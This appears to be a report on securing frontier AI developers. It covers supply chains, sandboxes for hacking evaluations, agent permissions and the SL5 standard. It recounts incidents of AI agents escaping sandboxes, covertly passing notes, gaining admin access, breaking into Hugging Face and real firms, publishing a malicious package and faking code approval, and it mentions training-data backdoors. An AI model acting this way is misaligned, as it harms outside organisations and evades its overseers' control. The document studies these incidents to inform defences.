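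Government deadlines will push some developers to adopt quantum-resistant cryptography. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for American national security systems must use it, which affects any developer that sells models for classified work. Cloudflare's *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone* notes that federal contractors must meet the new standards by the end of 2030. Sources differ on the deadline for agencies. Otto gives 2030 for the whole transition, while Matishak and Martin give 2035, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems of 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures.

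A developer can start by listing everywhere it uses public-key cryptography, including in its suppliers' products. It can then prioritize changing the connections that carry weights and their keys, because that traffic is the most valuable for an attacker to record.

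## How can training code, test environments and internal AI agents be secured?

Attackers can steal a model's weights through the systems around them, even if the developer encrypts the weights, limits outgoing data and requires two people to approve access. Anyone who can change the program that loads the weights can make it save a copy. Someone who steals an administrator's key may be able to approve their own request for access. Suppliers also hold keys. Developers often test new models on machines that share internal services with the rest of the company.

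Someone who can edit the training code or data can also sabotage a model without stealing anything. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that 250 planted documents were enough to give models of up to 13 billion weights a simple backdoor. The documents were a tiny fraction of the training data, and they made the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The researchers did not show that more dangerous behaviour is as easy to plant.

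### Code, data and borrowed software

The basic protection against tampering is to have a second engineer review every change to important code before it takes effect. The developer then signs the finished program cryptographically and sets its machines to run only signed programs. If an intruder alters the program afterwards, it no longer matches its signature and won't run. Many software companies already work this way. An AI developer can start with the code that trains models, loads weights or controls access, then extend these protections to other code.

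Reviewing code is getting harder because AI writes so much of it. Claude now writes a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic has added automated review of changes to its infrastructure code. Automated review can catch mistakes that a tired person would miss, but it works better alongside human approval than in place of it.

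The reviewer also has to be independent of the author. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times on models with internet access and reduced safeguards. In the most serious case that ai.rud.is describes, an agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks) offered a public software project a real bug fix with malicious code hidden inside. It then used a second account to make the change look approved. A developer can prevent this internally by counting only approvals from named employees logged in with a hardware key.

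Signing proves that a program came from the developer's build system, so it doesn't help if an intruder controls that system. In 2020, the software company SolarWinds sent signed updates containing malicious code to thousands of customers because intruders had tampered with its build process.

Much of the code in an AI system comes from public packages written outside the company. A developer can list the packages it uses, fix the exact version and checksum of each, and have its machines download them only from an internal store. It can also wait a few days before accepting new packages. During a test in 2026, a Claude model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed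 it, and that 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in that time. A one-day wait would have protected all of them. Urgent security fixes need an exception, since attackers now exploit some flaws within hours.

Developers can also record a checksum for each training dataset when they collect it, which lets them detect any later change. Checksums won't reveal text that somebody poisoned before it was collected, so developers should also record where each part of the dataset came from and keep old model checkpoints. If they find poisoned data, they can go back to a checkpoint from before the model was trained on it.

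### Keys and suppliers

Attackers often use a valid key they have found or stolen, because this is easier than breaking software. A developer can limit the damage by issuing keys that expire within hours and work for only one job. It can also give staff separate accounts for research and production, so an attacker who takes over an experimental machine can't use the same login to reach customer services or stored weights. Anthropic now requires its internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate, and its computing clusters block all outgoing traffic unless someone has allowed it.

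These controls also have to cover suppliers. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained a key to its models. They worked for data-labelling vendors, which hire people to write and rate model answers, and had exploited a flaw in the platform used to collect their feedback. According to The Next Web, the access lasted several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not reach weights or customer data.

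It is unclear from the sources whether this was the same episode that SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) covered that month, in which a forum group had used Mythos Preview since its limited release. In either case, a key that worked only for the models the contractors needed would have blocked access to Mythos Preview. Making the key expire sooner would have helped less, because the contractors could have used the flaw again to get a new one, though each attempt would have been another chance to detect them.

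Anthropic found a larger problem on the same platforms, where about 50,000 people used its models from May 2025 to April 2026 without the filters that block help with biological weapons. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged. Vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic wrote that a malicious person could probably have got a job with a vendor. Anthropic later reviewed the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse.

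A supplier audit should therefore include practical tests as well as a questionnaire. The developer can list every key the supplier holds and what each one opens, check how the supplier vets its staff, and confirm that accounts close when people leave. It can also log in as a contractor and make a request that the filters should block. Cathedral entered Anthropic's business systems through outside software, which suggests that suppliers with no role in AI research need the same checks.

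### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack. They turn off some safeguards to measure its full ability, and run it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it from affecting real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their sandboxes during a test called ExploitGym and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

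In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traced the escape to an internal store of software packages that ran on Artifactory. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could reach the store, which could reach the internet. Many research workloads also shared one login for the store. Agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used them to send their own requests to the internet. They also left notes for each other in the store, which let separate test runs share their findings.

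| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note in the store asking for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store; around this time, an internal team sees notes and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the store |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
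| 4–7 July | The store fails under the agents' activity; OpenAI finds the break-in, rebuilds the store and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again through a different flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects the two incidents, tells Hugging Face and discloses its role |

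Agents had unintended internet access on and off for almost eight weeks. They entered Hugging Face partly by using 14 user logins left exposed in a public dataset, then ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it three days before OpenAI's alert. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens and said that serious alerts would now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

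The agents also attacked OpenAI, gaining administrator control of a research cluster on 19 July and reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for security tools. They had also replaced a trusted program in the store with their own version, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran it. If the machines had checked a signature before running the program, they would have rejected the replacement.

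OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the 27 June alert. The team that saw the notes in May had also noticed something important, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the agents were communicating. They closed the flaws they had found, removed the shared login from new workloads and restored the agents' access to the store, but the repair lasted less than two days.

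After the second escape, OpenAI removed the store from this research environment. It now requires high-risk model code to run in stronger sandboxes based on virtual machines, with two separate layers of network control, so that a flaw in one layer should not be enough to allow an escape. It also stopped training and running the research model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company quarantined that model's weights and delayed its most advanced training runs.

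An internal package store is a sensible defence against malicious software, but OpenAI made the mistake of letting untrusted agents use one that could reach the internet. A safer design uses one machine to download and check packages, and a second, with no internet connection, to distribute only approved copies.

### Anthropic's tests that were online by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. All three involved test environments built by Irregular, an outside partner. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines had internet access, but Claude was told in its instructions that they did not.

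The models didn't need to break out of anything. One was looking for a fictional company, attacked a real company with the same name, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model that published the package on PyPI collected credentials from a security company's scanner and used them to go further into that company's systems. Another scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

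Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the attacks. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed and which had gone unnoticed for more than six months. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious.

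Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The later assessment found that the models had dismissed strong evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their task recklessly. Better training might make such behavior less likely, but Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

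Developers can check for this mistake in minutes by trying to open an outside website from the sandbox before each test. That check would have missed OpenAI's problem, because its sandboxes had no direct internet connection. To find an indirect route, developers have to attack the sandbox and every service it can reach.

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to check the sandbox's settings before every evaluation. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the service that runs the model, and the key for that service stays outside the sandbox. Anthropic also asks partners to have the model look for weaknesses and try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. A failed escape attempt is evidence only about the model that made it, so developers need to repeat the exercise with each more capable model.

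Partners must also check that a test can be solved, because agents often look for another solution when the intended one is blocked. OpenAI's experience supports this. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. Anthropic also wants prompts to state boundaries as instructions, such as "do not use the internet", because a statement that there is no internet can turn out to be false.

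Anthropic has added an automatic check that blocks attempted escapes, ends the task and alerts a person. The company restarted internal and external cyber evaluations once these measures were in place. All of these measures are available now, although building a realistic test without internet access takes extra work.

### AI agents as users with privileges

Developers also use agents for everyday work such as writing code and running experiments. For security purposes, an agent is a user with a login, and it can make mistakes or follow malicious instructions hidden in a document. Gekker and colleagues asked experts to rank priorities for AI security, and permission systems for agents came third in importance. Some of Gekker's team have a commercial interest in this result. One co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, and three work for Irregular, which the paper discloses.

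The first step is to give each agent its own identity, linked to the employee who started it. When agents share a login, like the one for OpenAI's package store, staff can't easily tell which agent took an action or block one agent without blocking the rest. Any helper agents that an agent starts also need their own identities, with no more access than the agent that started them.

An agent's permissions should cover its current task and little else. An agent that fixes a web page, for example, doesn't need to read training data. The system that the agent uses should enforce these limits, because the agent's own software may be set up wrongly. In the Anthropic incident where an agent deleted many jobs on a sensitive cluster, old instructions had led the main agent to start helpers with their permission checks turned off, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic has since added controls that would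 very likely have prevented this. If the cluster had blocked each user's agents from deleting other users' jobs, it would have limited the damage whatever the agent's settings.

Developers can also run their own agents with the safeguards they already give customers. In OpenAI's review system, a second model checks actions that need extra permissions. In preliminary tests on records of the Hugging Face incident, this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. When OpenAI ran its models with the instructions and software from its coding product, they attacked infrastructure outside their task less than one-hundredth as often. These results come from re-creating a known incident, so they may overstate how well the safeguards would work against a new problem. Tests of a model's full hacking ability still have to run without some of these safeguards, so they need the strongest sandboxes.

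Developers can limit an agent's money, computing time, number of helpers and the amount of text it generates while reasoning. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the improvised message board when they were allowed more reasoning. Anthropic's four incidents involved runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours. In the PyPI case, the model also tried to get money to pay for a phone number. If a task normally takes two hours, a developer could pause the agent after four and have a person decide whether it should continue. An agent can do a lot of harm in four hours, so the time limit works best with narrow permissions.

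Staff also need a quick way to stop agents, and permission to use it without proving that something is wrong. OpenAI is building tools to halt every run of a given task or type of agent at once. It now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Under that rule, the test that raised the alert on 27 June would probably have stopped that day.

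Stopping an agent's program may not be enough. On 19 July, agents in a new test run found key material that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI's staff also had to delete 22 administrator accounts that models had created. A developer should therefore cancel the agent's keys, stop its helpers and search for anything it has left behind. Practising this on a harmless agent would show how long it takes.

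### Protecting algorithmic insights

The same code and internal documents contain algorithmic insights, which a developer can't confine to a few guarded places as it can its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat protecting these insights as an addition to weight security, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main principle is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that fewer people and devices hold the whole picture. The divisions become stricter from the second of their five security levels to the fifth. The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice and add little to the daily workload. The third adds formal data classification, a programme to counter insider threats, divided networks and checks on suppliers. They think a company could do all this and still work in a fairly normal way. They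 describe what each level requires but leave developers to decide which insights to protect at that level.

Data classification means labelling information by how much harm its loss would cause, then attaching rules to each label. The four labels below are an illustration rather than RAND's own scheme.

| Label | Example | Who may see it | Where it may be kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | A published paper | Anyone | Anywhere |
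| Internal | A guide to the company's coding tools | All staff | Company accounts and devices |
| Restricted | Results of recent training experiments | Named teams | Approved research systems |
| Highly restricted | The full training method for the next model | A short list of named people | A separate workspace with no outside applications |

Software can enforce many of these rules. For example, it can block uploads of restricted files to personal accounts, like those Linwei Ding made at Google. The rules have to apply to AI agents too. If an agent can search every document in the company, anyone who can query it may be able to read documents restricted to other teams. An agent should have access only to what the person using it is allowed to see.

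Labels stop being useful if staff mark everything as highly restricted, because people then need exceptions to do ordinary work. Each restricted project should have an owner who sets its label and reviews it every few months. A method needs little protection once a competitor has published it.

Dividing knowledge also slows research. Teams may repeat each other's failed experiments, and fewer people can spot an error. A developer can reduce these problems by strictly protecting a few valuable methods and sharing the rest more freely, though staff may not recognise an important idea until many colleagues have heard about it.

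Researchers may accidentally reveal a method while talking to a friend at a conference, which labels on files can't prevent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this kind of sharing a major risk that technical controls alone cannot address. Developers can tell staff which topics they must not discuss outside the company, and review talks and papers before researchers present them.

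## Which measures must be started now because they take years?

When a measure takes years to prepare, a developer can do the slow parts early and decide later whether to deploy it. For an isolated network, a company can construct a suitable building and lay internal cables while everyone works as before. Staff lose web search and outside software only when the company deploys the network by cutting its connections to the outside world. The company therefore spends much of the money during preparation but avoids most of the inconvenience until deployment.

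An option does not protect the weights until the company uses it. If a spy copies the weights in March and the company isolates its network in June, the spy still has them. The approach therefore relies on managers deciding to use the option before the weights are stolen.

### The task force and its draft standard

The SL5 Task Force wrote the draft standard for SL5, RAND's highest security level. It aims to let American AI companies activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to, according to its page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It began in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. One group, made up of company decision-makers, national security leaders, data centre operators and chip providers, looks for obstacles. A second group, made up of engineers and researchers, works on solutions and had grown to about 100 people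 by March 2026.

The draft's acknowledgments list OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief, a former security chief of Google DeepMind and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. According to the draft, being thanked does not imply endorsement, so the list is not evidence that any company has agreed to build what the draft describes.

Lisa Thiergart, who leads the task force, doubts that AI companies can simply copy the methods governments use to protect secrets from each other. In a 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart said that American security clearances take too long, that many key technical staff are not US citizens, and that strict limits on sharing information would slow research too much. Few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert, so the draft allows offices in places like San Francisco to join the isolated network if they follow the same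 building rules.

Thiergart and colleagues dated the draft March 2026 and published it that May. They limited it to requirements with long lead times because a company cannot add these at short notice. They wrote it as additions to a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so a company that already uses the catalogue can see what is new. SL5 also requires many ordinary controls that the draft leaves out, so a company that met every requirement in the draft would still not be at SL5.

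The target is 2028 or 2029 because AI may be doing most AI research by then. OpenAI has said it expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Thiergart and colleagues think a developer at that stage will gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so they designed the network so that the public can't reach any part of it. A developer that also wanted to sell access would need a copy of the model outside this network, with weaker protection.

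The table sorts the draft's main requirements by when a developer has to act. The draft does not divide them this way itself.

| Area | Slow work to start now | What can wait for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Site, power, continuous walls, shielding, double-door entrances | Banning phones and other wireless devices |
| Hardware | Agreeing security features with chip makers | Running only signed code on the chips |
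| Networks | Separate cables, encryption devices, links that are physically slow | Cutting outside connections |
| Staff | Background checks, interviews, a team to watch for insider threats | Removing access from people without the right level of vetting |

### The isolated network

The draft describes one network inside another. The outer network has no connection to the internet and holds most research. It contains Weight Enclaves, groups of machines that hold the protected weights and do all the work that needs them, such as training. (They are much larger than the enclaves inside a processor.) Nobody may write code interactively in a Weight Enclave, and every program must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs there. AI models can still write and run experiments quickly in the outer network, in confined environments without access to the weights.

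Hardware limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. Under the draft, this limit should prevent theft even if nobody notices the attempt, which is a much stricter requirement than slowing a theft to gain time. The draft doesn't specify a limit, but the egress formula can be used to estimate its scale. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take five years at a cap of about 51 kilobits per second. If the thief can compress the weights sixteenfold, the cap would have to fall to about 3 kilobits per second to keep the theft at five years. That is roughly 100 tokens of uncompressed text per second for the whole enclave.

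Researchers would have to keep most of the model's output inside. Thiergart and colleagues suggest combining results before sending them, or releasing only a high-level plan for a less capable model to carry out.

Each Weight Enclave has to fit in one building, and no cable may link it directly to another. Staff would carry larger transfers between them on encrypted drives. A courier who delivers a one-terabyte drive each day moves as much data as a connection running at 93 megabits per second, and a daily box of a hundred such drives is equivalent to 9.3 gigabits per second. The delay is a bigger problem than the volume, because chips that train a model together normally exchange results after every step. The draft mentions a form of training that combines results once a day, but calls the idea speculative.

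Other traffic between buildings on the outer network passes through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different supplier, so a spy who has found a flaw in one still has to get through the other. The draft leaves open whether even this is enough against a state.

The network also needs new data, which may contain text planted to sabotage a model. Incoming data therefore goes first to a separate area for automatic checks, and a person reviews anything they flag. These checks cannot yet reliably stop a skilled attacker, so the draft also recommends that companies fund research on better ones.

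Running a finished model on a closed network is already practical. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* describes a sharp rise in the use of AI models on restricted networks and with classified data. Developing a new model on a closed network is harder, because researchers constantly need outside data and new code.

### The building

The draft calls the areas that may hold protected information Red Zones. The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form one continuous barrier that also muffles sound and has no windows unless a safety code requires them. Every pipe, duct and power cable makes a hole in it, so builders have to plan the shielding before they start. Dedicated power equipment stops an eavesdropper from measuring the current to learn about the calculations. Guards have to respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the company stores its secrets.

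Machines in a Weight Enclave also need shielded racks, which weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold cut in power. One reason for this extra layer is that an advanced AI model might vary its machine's emissions to send messages out. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether the racks need the full 100 decibels.

Connecting a new data centre to the grid may take longer than building it. *Multiscale Grid Intelligence to Fight AI Data Centre Grid Defection* reports that the wait for a connection in the US or Europe can exceed five years. A developer that applied in December 2026 and waited that long would get power after the end of 2031. To be ready by 2029, it would have to use a site that already has power, or generate its own.

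### The chips

Chip designers have to include security features before they send the design to the factory. The draft calls for each AI chip to have a built-in identity, run only signed code, encrypt its links to other chips and resist physical tampering. The chip should also control access to its own memory. When encrypted data arrives, it would block the server from reading the relevant memory, decrypt the data, do the calculation, and then encrypt the result before letting the server read that memory again. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't yet meet the memory requirement, because their memory protection depends on a protected area in the server's main processor.

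Even if a chip runs only signed code, an intruder could steal the weights by running approved programs in a harmful order. For example, one program might copy numbers between two parts of the memory, and another might send results to the server. Each is harmless alone, but together they could send out the weights. The chip could refuse any sequence that the developer had not approved, but this requires the manufacturer's help. Alternatively, the developer could merge many small programs into a few large ones and check that these leak nothing in any combination. This takes more engineering, but the developer can start without waiting for a new chip.

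Chip schedules leave little time to add new features. AMD unveiled Helios, a rack of 72 AI chips, in 2025, and mass production will begin in the second quarter of 2027, according to ABI Research's *Advancing AI 2026* (2026). That gap is about two years, and design work starts before the announcement. A feature that no chip maker has started on by now will probably not be available in 2028. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that developers have limited bargaining power because there are so few suppliers. They would probably have more influence if they asked for the same features together.

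### The staff

The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone completes a form modelled on the US government's questionnaire for security clearances, and the company checks the answers against sources that private employers may lawfully use. For the top two levels, the company also interviews the candidate and their referees. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. A data centre that runs day and night would need many such people, and the company must find and vet them before it can switch to these rules.

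Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough against a leading state. They also don't know how to vet foreign staff to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring California and Illinois law would allow. A later US presidential memorandum, from June 2026, lists help with vetting among the ways agencies can support AI companies, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

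### Preparation that costs little

Companies can do some of the preparation without a new building or a new chip. In the short post *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* (chief information security officer), Yonatan Cale suggests projects that would prepare a company for an isolated network with little effect on its engineers' work. Cale assumes that the security team has more money than attention, and so mostly suggests projects the team can delegate.

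One type of project completes the slow part of a measure and leaves out the part that disrupts people's work. Cale's example is to lay extra network cables in the building but leave them unused for now. If the company later needs a separate network, it can connect machines to these cables without opening walls and ceilings.

The company can use other projects to find out what an isolated network would disrupt. With employees' consent, it records which websites they use, then looks for a replacement for each. It can download a copy of Wikipedia. For social media, it can give some employees a second computer for personal use and ask how they like it. The records will probably include sites that nobody on the security team had thought of, and it is much better to find these before the network is disconnected.

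Cale would also test secure tools with engineers while the engineers are still free to reject them. Suppose the security team builds a safer way to access the weights, and the engineers complain that it is too slow. They can go back to their old method while the team improves the tool. If the company waits until security is urgent, it will have to force everyone to use whatever the team can build in a hurry.

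A voluntary trial leaves the old, less secure method open while it runs, and the engineers who volunteer may be more patient than the rest. A company could deal with the second problem by having one whole team use the new tool for a week, including the people who dislike it.

### Will AI do the work faster?

Some AI safety researchers think security will get much easier, because the developers that most need SL5 will also have very capable AI to help with it. A lot of security work is too tedious for people to do thoroughly. Suppose a company's employees type 200,000 commands a day on sensitive machines. Checking each one for ten seconds would take 556 hours, a full day's work for about 70 people. An AI model could check them all, block the most dangerous and pass a few hundred to human reviewers.

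AI could also investigate every alert and write the long, exact lists of permissions that few companies bother to maintain. It could take over some risky jobs too. For example, instead of typing commands on a server, an administrator would describe the task in English and a model would write the commands. This would make it much harder for a dishonest administrator to hide a theft inside a complicated command.

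Sceptics worry that an AI system with access to every log and permission would be the best target in the company. A disloyal employee might find a prompt that tricks it, and an attacker who controlled it could delete evidence or frame whoever noticed the attack. The AI agents that took over an OpenAI research cluster in July 2026 obtained credentials for security tools. It is also hard to test whether an AI-designed defence works, because it has to withstand attacks that nobody has thought of, and the models that check a design may miss the same flaws as the model that produced it.

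A monitoring model can't check activity that the company never recorded, and many companies don't record everything because the volume is so large. Engineers may also resist losing access they are used to, or leave for a competitor. They would probably object less if asking the AI to do a job were faster than doing it themselves.

Attackers will have strong AI too. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) notes that Anthropic slowed the release of its Mythos 5 model because it could be used for hacking.

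The argument for waiting until AI can help is fairly convincing for software. Permissions, code review and monitoring could all improve quickly, and better monitoring might make up for some weaknesses in vetting. The argument is much weaker for buildings, grid connections and chip factories, where most of the delay has little to do with a shortage of security experts. A developer that expects a lot from AI could reasonably postpone some software projects, but it should still commission any new buildings now.

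### Paying for the wrong design

The main objection to starting early is that a developer may pay for protection it never needs, or for the wrong kind. The draft gives grounds for this worry. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building, which could make an enormous difference to the cost, and they expect to revise the draft significantly.

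Developers have no complete official design to follow. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft published in July 2026, covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power systems, suppliers and staff to a related project. The agenda for a NIST workshop that month (NIST, 2026) includes talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3, a government framework and a new set of building rules called AI705. Older standards are a poor substitute. FAI found that the most common ones were not designed for AI training and rarely require enough protection against leaking signals.

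The usual reply is that preparation works like insurance, which can be worth buying even if the buyer never makes a claim. Preparing is worthwhile if

cost of preparing < chance of needing it × chance that the design works × loss it would prevent

Suppose preparation costs $1 billion, the developer has a 20% chance of needing SL5, and the design has a 50% chance of working. The preparation then pays for itself if it would prevent a loss of more than $10 billion. The theft of a model that can automate AI research could plausibly cost the world far more than that, but much of the loss would fall on people outside the company, so a developer that counts only its own losses may spend too little. This is one reason to consider public support, such as Nevo's proposed national programme, which also aims to keep the option of SL5 open.

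A developer can also reduce the waste by starting with work that almost any design would need, such as separate cables, vetted staff and a site with secure power. It can test the more doubtful parts on a small scale. The task force is now building prototypes of mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers, according to *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile on the website of MATS, an AI safety training programme. Before anyone builds a full-sized data centre with a very low cap on outgoing data, for instance, a mock one could show that researchers can't work under that cap.

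Developers have less room for this kind of caution with chips. A developer that waits for a final standard before talking to manufacturers will have to choose among chips the manufacturers have already designed.

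## How do expert workshops arrive at their recommendations?

Much of the advice on securing frontier AI developers comes from panels of experts because there is little hard data. Spies don't disclose what they steal, and many victims never find out. There is even less data on stolen model weights. In 2024, RAND knew of one leak of a leading model, Meta's Llama, and arguably a second, from the French company Mistral. Both leaks came from outsiders who already had permission to use the model. Since then, no frontier developer appears to have reported that an intruder stole its weights.

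Experiments can't easily fill this gap. Suppose a measure would cut a developer's annual chance of having its weights stolen from 10% to 5%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, would need about 430 years of company experience with the measure and another 430 without it. With ten developers, five in each group, the trial would last 86 years, and it would work only if every theft were discovered.

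Experts can draw on secret or confidential experience that they cannot publish. But a panel's recommendations also depend on who takes part, what the organisers ask and how they combine the answers.

### From 60 ideas to two lists

*AI Security Priorities*, the agenda by Gekker and colleagues, describes its method in enough detail to check. Researchers from RAND and Irregular invited 30 senior people to an interview, and five took part. The researchers used their interview notes to list 60 possible projects.

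The researchers then held a workshop with 14 unpaid participants, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The participants suggested more projects, and the researchers merged the duplicates, which left 68. Each participant rated the importance of the projects from 1 to 5 alone before discussing the ratings in a small group. This order is sensible because it keeps a senior or talkative person from swaying the scores. But the researchers report no second vote, so the scores would not reflect any opinions that changed during the discussion.

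Seven more experts, out of about 20 invited, rated how much effort each project would take, including the difficulty of getting organisations to cooperate. Finally, two researchers searched public sources for work already under way on each project, and counted only efforts large enough to make substantial progress. The team combined the results in one formula:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

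The added 1 stands for the new project. If three groups are already working on a problem, the formula assumes that a fourth would contribute a quarter of the result.

Before averaging the importance ratings, the team converted them to a much steeper scale based on the wording of the scoring guide. A rating of 1 became −10, 2 became 0, 3 became 1, 4 became 10, and 5 became 100. One rating of 5 therefore counted as much as ten ratings of 4.

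For example, suppose ten people rate a project, and seven give it a 4 (worth 10) and three give it a 5 (worth 100). Its average importance is (7 × 10 + 3 × 100) ÷ 10 = 37. Gekker and colleagues did not publish the effort scores, so assume an average effort of 10 and one existing effort. The project's cost-effectiveness is then 37 ÷ (10 × 2) = 1.85. With three existing efforts instead of one, it would be 37 ÷ (10 × 4), or about 0.93.

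The table shows the ten highest-ranked items on each measure, with their scores.

| Rank | Most important | Score | Most cost-effective | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI | 46.89 | A public hub of AI security guidance and tools | 2.29 |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | 46.75 | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (hired attacks that look for weaknesses) | 1.27 |
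| 3 | Permission systems for AI agents | 46.00 | Plans for responding to incidents | 1.00 |
| 4 | Confidential computing | 42.73 | Risk management for AI agents | 0.84 |
| 5 | Research on using AI to write more secure code | 41.00 | Studying how AI could attack the systems it runs on | 0.65 |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships for large security investments | 38.50 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | 0.59 |
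| 7 | Methods for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | Technical security standards | 0.54 |
| 8 | A tamper-proof module for weights | 35.54 | Studying which AI capabilities lead to which effects on society | 0.53 |
| 9 | Mathematical proof that an AI system cannot take certain actions | 35.20 | An agreed vocabulary | 0.51 |
| 10 | Risk management for AI agents | 33.14 | Government background checks for sensitive staff | 0.48 |

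Many of these projects are for governments, funders or researchers. A developer could help with most of them but could put few of them in place within a month.

### Why the two lists differ

Only information sharing and risk management for AI agents are on both lists, and both are there because the team merged three information-sharing projects that participants had rated separately. Two of the projects had scored high on importance and low on cost-effectiveness, and the third, on reporting incidents, had made the top ten only for cost-effectiveness. The merged item qualified for both lists. The merger also freed a place among the most important items, and risk management for agents moved up from eleventh to fill it.

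Methods for auditing AI companies was the only project whose original scores put it in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. It ranked second on cost-effectiveness, with a score of 1.74, but the team listed it only under importance and gave its place on the cost-effectiveness list to background checks, which had ranked eleventh. The team wanted the final set of 18 projects to represent both measures equally. That is a reasonable aim for an agenda, but readers who see only the published lists would not know that audits scored so well on both.

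Confidential computing and the weight module rank fourth and eighth on importance, but neither comes close to the ten most cost-effective projects because the formula divides importance by a combination of effort and the number of existing efforts. Calculated from the published scores, this divisor is about 4 for the guidance hub and roughly 2,000 for confidential computing. Even if every participant had given confidential computing a 5 for importance, its cost-effectiveness would have been only about 0.05, a tenth of the lowest score in the top ten.

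The formula estimates how much one more project would add, which helps a funder decide where to put money. Existing work by other companies lowers the score for confidential computing because a newcomer would add less. The low score is no reason for a developer to avoid confidential computing, since the same work means there are already products it can buy to protect its weights.

### How much one vote can matter

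Gekker and colleagues published the average and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of each project's ratings, but not the individual ratings. For some projects, only one set of ratings fits both figures. For example, twelve people must have rated the guidance hub, with one giving it a 5, one a 4, five a 3, four a 2 and one a 1.

Almost all of the hub's average importance of 8.75 comes from one person's rating of 5. If that person had chosen 4 instead, the average would have been 1.25 and the cost-effectiveness 0.33, and the hub would have dropped from first place to outside the top ten.

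The deterrence strategy's first-place ranking on importance is nearly as fragile. Participants could skip projects, and only nine rated this one. Four gave it a 5, two a 4, two a 3 and one a 2. If one of the four participants who gave it a 5 had given it a 4 instead, the project would have fallen from first to seventh among the original 68.

These results follow from the steep scale. Suppose twelve people rate two projects. All twelve give the first a 4, for an average score of 10. Three give the second a 5 and nine give it a 2, for an average score of 25. The second project ranks well above the first, although three quarters of the group rated it near the bottom.

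A good argument for a steep scale is that a few security projects may be worth ten times as much as the rest, which an ordinary average of ratings from 1 to 5 would hide. But a steeper scale needs more raters to produce a stable result, and 14 is too few. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings and that small groups make the scores sensitive to individual judgements.

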